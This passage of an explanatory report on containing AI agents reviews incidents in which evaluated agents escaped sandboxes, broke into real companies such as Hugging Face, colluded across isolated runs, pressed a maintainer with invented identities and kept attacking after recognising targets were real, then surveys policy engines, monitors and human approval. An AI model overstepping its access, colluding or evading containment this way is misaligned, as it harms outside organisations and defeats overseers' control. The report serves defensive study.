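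In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people's vigilance.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself, though it might have blocked the actions as they happened. UK AISI is now adding such monitoring and detailed network controls, which its other evaluations already had. Staff will also have to justify internet access for each test.

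### Anthropic's misconfigured connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic meant to run without internet access. Its Claude models were told in the prompt that they had none. But the tests ran at an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company noticed, and Anthropic began checking old records only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

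Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of them. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In a fifth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into another company's application.

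The prompt made matters worse by falsely telling Claude there was no internet, so Claude took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, then convinced itself otherwise. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is a fair description of the open connection, but less so of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the target was real.

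Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised more continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its suppliers. It also acknowledges that somebody could have checked every internet path before the tests began. A simple way to check would have been to run a harmless program in the sandbox that tried to open an outside website.

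### OpenAI's boundary and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that could fetch from the internet. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated this sandbox.

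The boundary failed at the package store, which had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Agents exploited these flaws to reach the internet. They also used the store to leave messages for agents in other runs, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

OpenAI had several chances to notice in time. In late May, an internal team observed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The store went down on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some of these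 signs and failed to act on others.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert had come on 19 July, by which time agents were also taking over parts of its research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

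OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents pooled their work and achieved things that none could have managed alone, so giving each agent a separate sandbox protected OpenAI much less than it expected.

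OpenAI has since removed the package store from this research environment. High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, even through another service, except through a cached service that certain tasks need. Network controls now apply both at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines around it.

The two layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer fails against one attack in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail against one attack in 10,000. But if both layers rely on the same package store, a single flaw can defeat them together, and the rate may stay close to one in 100. OpenAI now calls for controls that are independent of one another, but so far only OpenAI has provided evidence that its new ones work. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the company's plans for fixing the problem.

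OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It reached this conclusion in hindsight, and an alert helps only if staff act on it, which they had failed to do in June. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the recent incidents by warning that detection after the fact will not be enough.

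### From cyber tests to ordinary work

A shop shouldn't expect its refund agent to behave like these agents, because they had been told to break into computers and ran without some of the safeguards customers get. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. UK AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

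However, one early episode at OpenAI began with office work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents, but its sandbox prevented it from opening them. Although nobody had asked it to hack anything, it tried to break through the package store to get the documents, and failed. The agent was not a finished product, but agents that companies use also run into missing files and dead links.

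Many of the agents that caused trouble had tasks they couldn't finish. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. A deployer can reduce the pressure to finish by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. For instance, the refund agent should be able to pass a case to staff when the delivery record is missing, without this counting as a failure.

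An ordinary company could also make these human mistakes. A developer may leave internet access on because the agent once needed to download something, or may assume that a supplier has switched it off. A company may protect its main systems carefully but forget the package store that all its agents share. These mistakes do less damage when the agent has weaker hacking skills and no reason to attack, but they leave the same openings. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes that the NCSC wrote its advice for organisations of every size and for the public sector.

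A company may also be attacked by another organisation's agent, as Hugging Face was. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up, so that anyone who notices a problem knows whom to contact. Traceability doesn't restrict the agent, but it could have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's.

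### Isolation products and their tests

Most deployers will buy or download a sandbox instead of building one. Runtime isolation products, such as Nvidia's OpenShell, run an agent under ready-made restrictions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, comes with a sandbox. By default, the agent can write to its working folder but can't open outbound connections, and the operating system enforces this. Administrators can list domains to allow.

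One wrong setting may keep a product from enforcing the restrictions described in its documentation. The shop can check each restriction by running a harmless test program in the agent's place.

| What the test program attempts | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Open an unlisted website that the shop owns | The firewall refuses and logs the attempt |
| Reach the same website through each permitted service | The service refuses |
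| Read a file outside the working folder | The sandbox refuses |
| Change the sandbox's own network rules | The sandbox refuses |
| Fill the disk | The program hits its limit and the order system keeps running |
| Open any connection after staff have switched off the proxy | The connection fails |

The last test checks whether the network control fails closed, meaning it blocks traffic when the proxy is down. If traffic still gets through, the agent is confined only while the proxy works. The shop should repeat all the tests after every update, since a new version may change a default.

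The test with the shop's own website would have caught Anthropic's open connection in minutes. None of these tests would reliably have caught OpenAI's problem, because the package store had flaws nobody knew about. The shop can avoid that risk more easily than OpenAI could, because its refund agent needs the same few packages every day. The shop can install them in advance and run the agent without a package store.

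## Blocking prohibited actions outside the model

The firewall has to let the refund agent reach the broker that forwards refunds. A $40 refund to the customer who bought the lamp and a $40 refund to a thief both travel over that connection, so the firewall can't block one without blocking the other. To block only the refund to the thief, the shop needs a policy engine that checks where each refund is going.

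### From a proposal to a verdict

When the agent decides to refund the lamp, the model writes a proposal in a fixed format that gives the operation, the order number, the account to pay and the amount. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the host program has to authorise each proposal. The paper offers no formal guarantee of safety, and somebody still has to write the authorisation rules.

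To apply a rule, the engine combines the proposal with information that the shop's own systems must supply and the agent must not be able to change. This includes current facts, such as who is logged in, what the order cost and which account paid for it. It also includes a record of earlier events, including refunds and customer profile changes. If the engine relied on the agent to report earlier refunds, a mistaken or manipulated agent could get the same order refunded twice.

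The engine then allows the action, denies it, or holds it until a person decides. It should deny any operation that no rule permits. It should also deny any request it can't evaluate because the order system is down, since otherwise prohibited actions could go through during an outage.

### Where the check belongs

The shop could run these checks in the harness, in a gateway between the harness and its tools, or in the payment system. OpenAI advises placing a control close to the effect, which is a reason to run them in the payment system, since every refund goes through it.

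The payment system can also prevent duplicate refunds by locking an order while it checks for earlier refunds and pays. Suppose a customer sends two messages about the same lamp and two copies of the agent handle them. Without the lock, each copy's harness could check for an earlier refund before the other has sent a payment, find none and send its own. The customer would then get $80.

However, the payment system has no record of the conversation, so it can't detect that the customer changed her profile five minutes ago unless the credential carries a session number and another system reports the change. If an outside company runs the payment system and doesn't accept the shop's rules, the broker is the next best place to enforce them, as long as only the broker holds the payment key.

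### A rule for new accounts

Under the shop's sheet, a customer who has closed the account she paid from needs help from staff to get a refund. Suppose this happens so often that the head of customer service wants to let the agent send refunds to any account saved in the customer's profile. Someone with a customer's stolen password could then add an account and request a refund to it. So the head of customer service also prohibits refunds to a payment account added in the same session.

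```
when the customer adds ACCOUNT during SESSION:
    record (SESSION, ACCOUNT) in the list of new accounts

when the agent proposes a refund to ACCOUNT during SESSION:
    if SESSION or ACCOUNT is missing, or the list is unavailable:  deny
    if (SESSION, ACCOUNT) is in the list of new accounts:          deny
    otherwise:                                  go on to the next rule
```

The profile system has to write to the list before it makes the account usable. If the entry arrives a minute late, a refund can go through in the meantime.

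The rule is a small state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a particular event happens. The engine keeps a separate state machine for each account in each session.

```
+----------------------+                           +----------------------+
|  A is established    |  customer adds account A  |  A is new            |
|  refund to A: pass   | ------------------------> |  refund to A: deny   |
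+----------------------+                           +----------------------+
```

No arrow leads back, so an account stays new until the session ends. The table shows two sessions, one in which a customer uses an old account and one in which somebody adds an account first.

| Session | Event | State of the account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The customer logs in, with account 1881 already in her profile | 1881 is established | None needed |
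| Permitted | The agent proposes $40 to account 1881 | 1881 is established | Pass to the next rule, then pay |
| Denied | The customer logs in and adds account 7302 | 7302 is new | None needed |
| Denied | The agent proposes $40 to account 7302 | 7302 is new | Deny |

In the second session, the engine denies the refund even if the customer has convinced the agent that her old bank has closed, because the engine doesn't read the conversation. If she is telling the truth, she still has to wait or ask staff for help.

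### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a specified bad event must never happen. His monitor watches a program's steps one at a time and stops the program when the next step would break the rule. It doesn't analyse the program beforehand or rewrite it. Schneider represents the rules as state machines. One of his examples forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file.

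A monitor can reject a run based only on the steps taken so far. Once it rejects those steps, nothing that might have come later could make the run acceptable. Every rule it enforces must therefore have an identifiable moment at which a run breaks it.

The engine can enforce "Never pay an unapproved account" by comparing the account in the proposal with a list of approved accounts just before the money leaves. It can't tell when "Every customer eventually gets an answer" has been broken, because an answer could still come however long the customer has waited. The shop can set a two-day deadline, but the engine can't make an answer arrive on time by refusing an action, so it can only raise an alarm.

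A monitor also can't enforce rules about secrets directly, because checking them requires comparing runs and it observes only one. Dongol's test for a leak, for example, compares an agent with an otherwise identical one that ignores planted text. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check in a single run, such as a ban on sending anything after the agent has read a secret, which also blocks some harmless messages.

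"Never mislead a customer" has the right form, because it forbids a bad event, but Schneider's result doesn't help if the monitor can't detect that event. Whether a reply misleads depends on the facts, what the customer already believes and how she reads it. "Your refund should arrive within three days" may be accurate on a Monday but misleading before a bank holiday. The shop can enforce a narrower rule, such as allowing a reply to state a refund amount only if the payment record shows the same amount. The staff who send the replies have to catch any misleading ones that this rule misses.

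### Rules that depend on earlier steps

There is still little evidence about policy engines for agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 4.7 per cent concerned weaknesses at the point where agents act, such as tool misuse.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more thorough tests. It introduces Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about the order of events, such as "before the agent reads an order, it must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer". Agent-C records every tool call with its inputs, its output and the relevant facts at the time. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the record and turns the record and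 the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then checks whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy every rule. If the solver finds none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another. It also discards the call if the solver fails to reach an answer.

Agent-C accepts some rules about future actions, such as a requirement to close a file after opening it. Because of the limit that Schneider identified, it can't make the model close the file, so it marks the session as an error if a required call is still missing when the session ends. The proof that sessions comply with the rules covers only those that end without this error.

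Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service, with a model playing the customer. They added 17 more tasks to each set, and in these the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, she asks for a refund to a PayPal account that wasn't used to pay for the order. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions prohibited this.

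The comparison included AgentSpec, an earlier system of hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, a model that checks each call against the policy, written in English. The table gives the shop results for an open model, Qwen3-32B. The times are averages over ordinary shop and airline tasks.

| Guard | Sessions that followed the policy | Ordinary tasks completed within the policy | Forbidden tasks that ended in harm | Time per ordinary task |
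|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 333 seconds |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 494 seconds |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% | 409 seconds |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% | 480 seconds |

The policy column covers ordinary tasks, where Agent-C's 100 per cent follows almost directly from its design because it refuses any call that breaks an encoded rule. The harm column is more informative because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful actions for each task separately. But with only 17 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent on similar tasks, since the rules could have gaps that these tasks did not expose.

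The guard more than doubled the number of completed tasks partly because a task counted as completed only if the agent had also followed the policy. Some of the unguarded agent's failures were therefore finished jobs that broke a rule. Agent-C also gives the model another attempt, so an agent that tries to read an order too early can identify the customer first and then carry on.

The gain was smaller with stronger models. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5's completion of the ordinary shop tasks rose from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent, and harm in the forbidden tasks fell from 29.4 per cent to zero. For GPT-5, completion rose from 71 to 73.6 per cent and harm fell from 3.9 per cent to zero. Qwen3-32B completed slightly more of the airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, but it broke the policy in about a fifth of the AgentSpec sessions.

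Qwen3-32B took 44 per cent longer on ordinary tasks with Agent-C than with no guard. A customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice the delay. A bigger problem for the shop is Agent-C's assumption that nothing else changes the records while it checks them. Two copies of the refund agent, or an agent and a clerk, working at the same time would break that assumption, so the payment system needs its own check for earlier refunds.

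### Tools that can do almost anything

The refund tool has a single operation, and the fields in the proposal describe what it will do. But a coding agent usually has a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. One short command can start a script that reads files, deletes them and opens connections, none of which has to appear in the command. A rule that checks the command's text has to anticipate every way of writing the same action.

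*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works from the text alone. A rule engine gives each proposed call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, suspicious patterns in the command and the folders involved. Deleting a database scores 0.95. The engine allows calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a reviewing model. If the reviewer is unsure, the system uses a further prompt to judge whether the call more likely came from the user's request or a planted instruction.

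SafeHarness also limits the damage a mistaken verdict can do. It sorts tools into five risk tiers and issues capability tokens, which are permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses. The harness checks the token before it consults the reviewing model, so the model doesn't have to judge calls the agent has no permission to make. If the system detects an attack, it restores an earlier saved state and withdraws the riskier tools until it has detected no further attacks for a while. The refund agent, for example, might hold a token for one refund in the next ten minutes. After a detected attack it could only draft replies, though restoring the saved state wouldn't recover refunds already paid.

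Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness across three types of harness and five attack scenarios. They report that, compared with an unprotected agent, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38 per cent and successful attacks by about 42 per cent on average, while preserving performance on the agents' main tasks. If these are relative reductions, more than half of the attacks that would succeed against an unprotected agent still succeeded. SafeHarness is useful as one layer of defence but falls far short of a hard limit.

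*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks a command's effects before allowing them. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds any outgoing messages in a local proxy. It then translates the recorded requests into basic actions from a set of eleven, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against a policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

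Tether is also stateful, so its verdicts depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a company lets its agent upload a status report but wants to keep its inventory file private. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because it labeled the report as sensitive when the agent copied the inventory into it. The label follows the data through any number of temporary files.

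This tracking is deliberately cautious. If a script reads the inventory and then writes unrelated content to the report, Tether still treats the report as sensitive. Sistla and colleagues measured the resulting false alarms on two collections of recorded coding jobs, using the same policy for both. Tether blocked every attack it could trace, but it also blocked 2.3 per cent of the harmless jobs in one collection and 5 per cent in the other. At those rates, a company whose coding agents did 200 harmless jobs a day would get roughly five to ten false alarms daily.

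The perfect score covers only jobs in which Tether could observe every action. Tether can't follow data through a database or a background service in any detail, although it can block all contact with them. The refund agent mostly queries databases and makes payments, so Tether suits a coding agent much better. Running every command in a copy and tracing it also takes time, but Sistla and colleagues designed the system so that a faster tracer can replace the prototype's.

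### Actions that never reach the check

AgentSpec, Agent-C and Tether can only check actions that reach them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from an ordinary tool call over the network to a job left with the computer's scheduler, and works out which paths a control can check from various positions. A gateway in front of the tools checks one path, or three if the company also sends local tools through it. A control inside the harness checks five. In principle, a control in the kernel can check at least 13.

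A control in the kernel can detect many actions but has little information about what they mean. For example, a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund both appear as a program opening a connection to the broker. A gateway can read the amount, but it can't check actions that don't pass through it.

Toyoda and colleagues tested their analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions through real products, with no model involved, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. With controls in both the harness and a gateway, the products checked all seven tool calls. They missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened connections directly or read credentials. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Together, the three controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

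According to the analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so adding a second gateway wouldn't help. They include background programs that outlive the call that started them, and requests that a tool sends back to the harness. The replayed actions covered only four of the 15 paths, including only one of these five, so most of the analysis is untested. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. They also count an action as checked even if the control judged it wrongly.

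The shop can avoid most of this problem by removing the refund agent's shell, direct connections and payment key, which leaves it few ways to act except through its three tools. A check in the payment system then covers any refund that arrives by another path, but it doesn't protect the customer data. A company that can't remove its agent's shell has to combine controls at different levels, as Toyoda and colleagues recommend.

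Before each run of the experiment, Toyoda and colleagues issued a prohibited action and started only after the control had blocked it and logged the denial. The shop could also take this precaution by submitting a prohibited refund to a test account every morning and keeping the agent switched off until the engine denies it.

### Rules that miss their purpose

A thief can get around the shop's rule for new accounts by adding an account, logging out, logging in again and asking for the refund in the new session. The engine will pass the request because the rule treats an account as new only in the session when it was added. The engine is working correctly, but the rule doesn't match the head of customer service's concern, which was recently added accounts. A rule that denied refunds to any account added less than three days ago would be closer to what she meant.

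The rule also depends on the word "adds". If customers can edit the number of a saved account, they can redirect a refund without adding anything. Similarly, an agent that may not refund a customer might still be able to send her a voucher or a free replacement of the same value. Denying every action that no rule permits helps, because a new voucher tool would be blocked until somebody wrote a rule allowing it. Writing rules about effects rather than specific actions also helps. Tether treats renaming a file as copying it and then deleting the original, so its rules about copying and deleting also apply to renaming.

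Experts make such mistakes as well. The written policy in Kamath and colleagues' shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formal rule accepts the original method or any account whose name contains the words "gift card", without checking that the card belongs to the customer. Kamath and colleagues call the rule a faithful translation, but on its own it permits more than the policy does. Another rule or the refund tool itself may check who owns the card.

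Writing formal rules takes skill, and Kamath and colleagues tried having Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop policy into them. Qwen3-8B performed exactly as well under the translated rules as under the hand-written ones. The comparison covered only ordinary tasks, in which no customer was looking for a gap in the rules, so a person should still read a translated rule before it takes effect.

Sistla and colleagues, whose own policy has about two dozen rules, call writing a realistic policy tedious and error-prone. Tether lets a policy writer state something that must never happen, such as the agent holding secret data, and tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to it. These proofs cover only the dangers that the writer thought to state. Sistla and colleagues have also proved that adding a permissive rule to a Tether policy can't cancel an existing denial,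 so adding an exception for vouchers can't accidentally reopen refunds to new accounts.

### Harm made of permitted steps

The agent's per-refund limit would allow it to issue a thousand $100 refunds. The shop's $20,000 daily cap limits the total only if the engine keeps one running sum for all copies of the agent. If ten copies each have their own counter, they can pay out $200,000 a day without any counter exceeding the cap.

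A running sum works because the steps add up to something the shop can measure. Tether's labels work similarly for data, where copying a file and uploading a report are each harmless alone but harmful in that order. Both methods require someone to foresee the combination and choose what to record, so the engine won't catch a combination that nobody foresaw.

Some harm breaks no rule that a system could check. For example, a coding agent may write a wrong formula into a file it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues exclude such attacks from Tether's scope, arguing that no formal guard could prevent them without also blocking useful work. A refund for a lamp that was never broken is the same kind of harm, and catching it requires examining the refund claim.

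### Rules or a reviewing model

A reviewing model can examine the claim. Unlike fixed rules, it can compare the photograph with the complaint, or detect that a coding agent has changed a formula for no reason related to its task. But models are unreliable reviewers, and Kamath and colleagues' results for DynaGuard show that they can obstruct ordinary work and still fail to prevent harm. DynaGuard raised compliance with the policy, but the agent completed fewer than one in ten ordinary tasks. Harm in the forbidden tasks was slightly higher than with no guard, although the difference was about three runs out of 51 and may be due to chance. DynaGuard is a small model, and a larger one might do considerably better.

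Inconsistency is another weakness. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring for sabotage on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught eight every time, so it must have caught the other 12 in some runs and missed them in others. An attacker who can try again benefits from that variation, whereas the shop can check in advance whether a fixed rule covers a particular attack.

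The two approaches work better together. SafeHarness applies its rules first and sends only the calls whose risk is unclear to a reviewing model. This reduces the compute needed for review, but a dangerous call that the rules score as low-risk never reaches the reviewing model.

IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a policy engine in Amazon's AgentCore that runs outside the agent's code and allows or denies actions under the customer's rules. Detectors from Check Point, a security company, look for planted instructions or sensitive data and report their findings to the engine. The announcement calls this enforcement deterministic, which is true of the engine's decision, since the same findings always lead to the same verdict. But if a detector misses a planted instruction, the engine has no finding to act on.

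For the refund agent, the safest arrangement is to let a reviewing model add refusals but never cancel one. The payment system enforces the $100 limit and the rule for new accounts regardless of the reviewing model's output. The model can also flag suspicious claims that satisfy every rule. If it makes a mistake, either an honest customer has to wait for a member of staff or a dishonest one gets at most $100.

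### Refusing, or offering another way

An agent still has its goal after an action is refused. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) quotes David Cottingham, the security company's chief product officer, who argues that a blocked agent looks for alternatives "no matter how risky that approach may be". Airlock Digital's product therefore returns the reason for a refusal and lets administrators add a permitted alternative. The company has published no measurements with this claim, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's tests, where agents that couldn't finish their tasks caused much of the trouble.

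Check Point compared blocking dangerous actions outright with offering the agent a safe alternative, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. Offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no protection. Check Point sells security products for agents, and ETN's report gives no figures, so the evidence is weak until someone independent repeats the experiments. These were also research tests and did not measure a commercial product.

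Agent-C's results are consistent with this, since it returns rejected calls to the model and its agents completed more tasks than unguarded ones. In the PayPal case, the agent passed the customer to a member of staff after Agent-C ruled out the refund. But Kamath and colleagues didn't test the same rules with and without a second attempt on the shop tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from allowing a second attempt.

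A refusal that explains its reason can also help an attacker. If the agent tells a thief that account 7302 is too new, the thief learns to come back in three days. The shop can instead have the engine return only the permitted options, which are to pay the original account or to pass the case to staff. People should write these options in advance. The engine must still check whichever one the agent picks as a new proposal, because the original account may have closed since the order, or the shop may already have refunded it.

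ETN reports that Check Point recommends redirecting an agent that is merely too persistent, but immediately stopping one that an attacker has taken over. A policy engine often can't tell the two apart, because both propose the same forbidden action. Attempts are easier to count. An agent that hasn't been taken over should need no more than one refusal once it has received the two permitted options, so the shop could withdraw the refund credential after the second refusal and send the case to staff.

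## Approval, alerts and escalation to a person

When the policy engine rules out a refund to a new account, the case goes to a member of staff. An approval request holds an action until a person decides on it, so it can prevent a wrong refund. The system can also raise an alarm to tell a person about something the agent is doing or has already done, but this can only prevent further wrong refunds.

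Approval requests go to a person in the loop, and alarms go to a person on the loop. One agent can need both and still do some work that nobody reviews. For example, a clerk must approve a $140 refund, the duty manager gets an alarm if small refunds come unusually fast, and nobody checks each time the agent reads an order. Turner reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for the agent's activity and to monitor it in real time.

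As users of coding agents gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which discusses Anthropic's usage data, new users approve actions individually and interrupt the agent in about 5 per cent of turns, while experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt in about 9 per cent.

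### When to ask, and what to show

The shop's sheet lists what needs approval, such as a refund above $100. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Under that rule, a person would have reviewed the patching agent's cleanup of the firewall logs before it ran. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending cases with missing information to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of silently blocking them.

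OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, but most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, although whoever approves it approves everything inside the script. Of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files in that study, 31 involved uninformative prompts.

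The shop's screen for a large refund might look like this.

```
Refund $140 to the card that paid for order 20718 (ending 1881)

Customer's claim:    dinner set arrived broken, photograph attached
Reason for asking:   amount is above the agent's $100 limit
Earlier refunds:     none on this order, two on others this month
Can we undo it?      only if the customer pays the money back
Open until:          4.30 p.m. today. No answer means no refund.
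```

The line about undoing the refund follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The shop's own systems must fill in every line except the customer's claim, because a manipulated agent could describe a payment to a thief as a routine refund.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the screen affects people's decisions about an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

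| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Without the history, an approver can miss a harmful request. For example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it. The fourth screen shows that the attachment came from the raw rows.

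Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 points, but this may be due to chance, since the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, the third and fourth screens each led to seven wrong approvals out of 30.

### One approval for one action

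When a clerk approves a payment of $140 to the customer's card, the approval covers only that amount and that card. The payment system therefore stores the exact proposal and computes a fingerprint from it, a short code that changes if any part of the proposal changes. When the agent returns with the approval, the system computes the fingerprint again and pays only if the two match. It accepts each approval only once and repeats its ordinary checks before paying. For a coding agent, the fingerprint has to cover the script as well as the command that starts it, or the agent could edit the script after a person approved the command.

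If nobody answers by 4.30, the shop pays nothing and the case moves to the duty manager's queue. An unanswered request has to count as refused because people fail to answer for many reasons other than consent. The clerk may be ill, or it may be two in the morning. If unanswered requests were approved, an attacker could send more requests than anyone can read and wait for the deadline to pass.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar default for its coding agent. After too many blocked actions, the agent asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is available. For a refund, this kind of default makes an honest customer wait until morning. For an agent that looks after machinery, doing nothing may be dangerous too, so its deployer has to choose a safe default for each action beforehand.

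### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's post says that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't by themselves prove that users are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake accepts 99.9 per cent of prompts.

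To find out how people respond to dangerous approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. They caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify asking its customers for approval less often. However, neither the study's setting nor Anthropic's motive easily explains the decline over a session.

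People did far better in two other studies. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests when using the plainest screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. But between a third and a half of the requests in these studies deserved refusal, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous one. The studies differ in other ways too, but people probably look less carefully for something they rarely find, and dangerous requests are rare in real deployments.

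Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 file-handling reports.

### Remedies for approval fatigue

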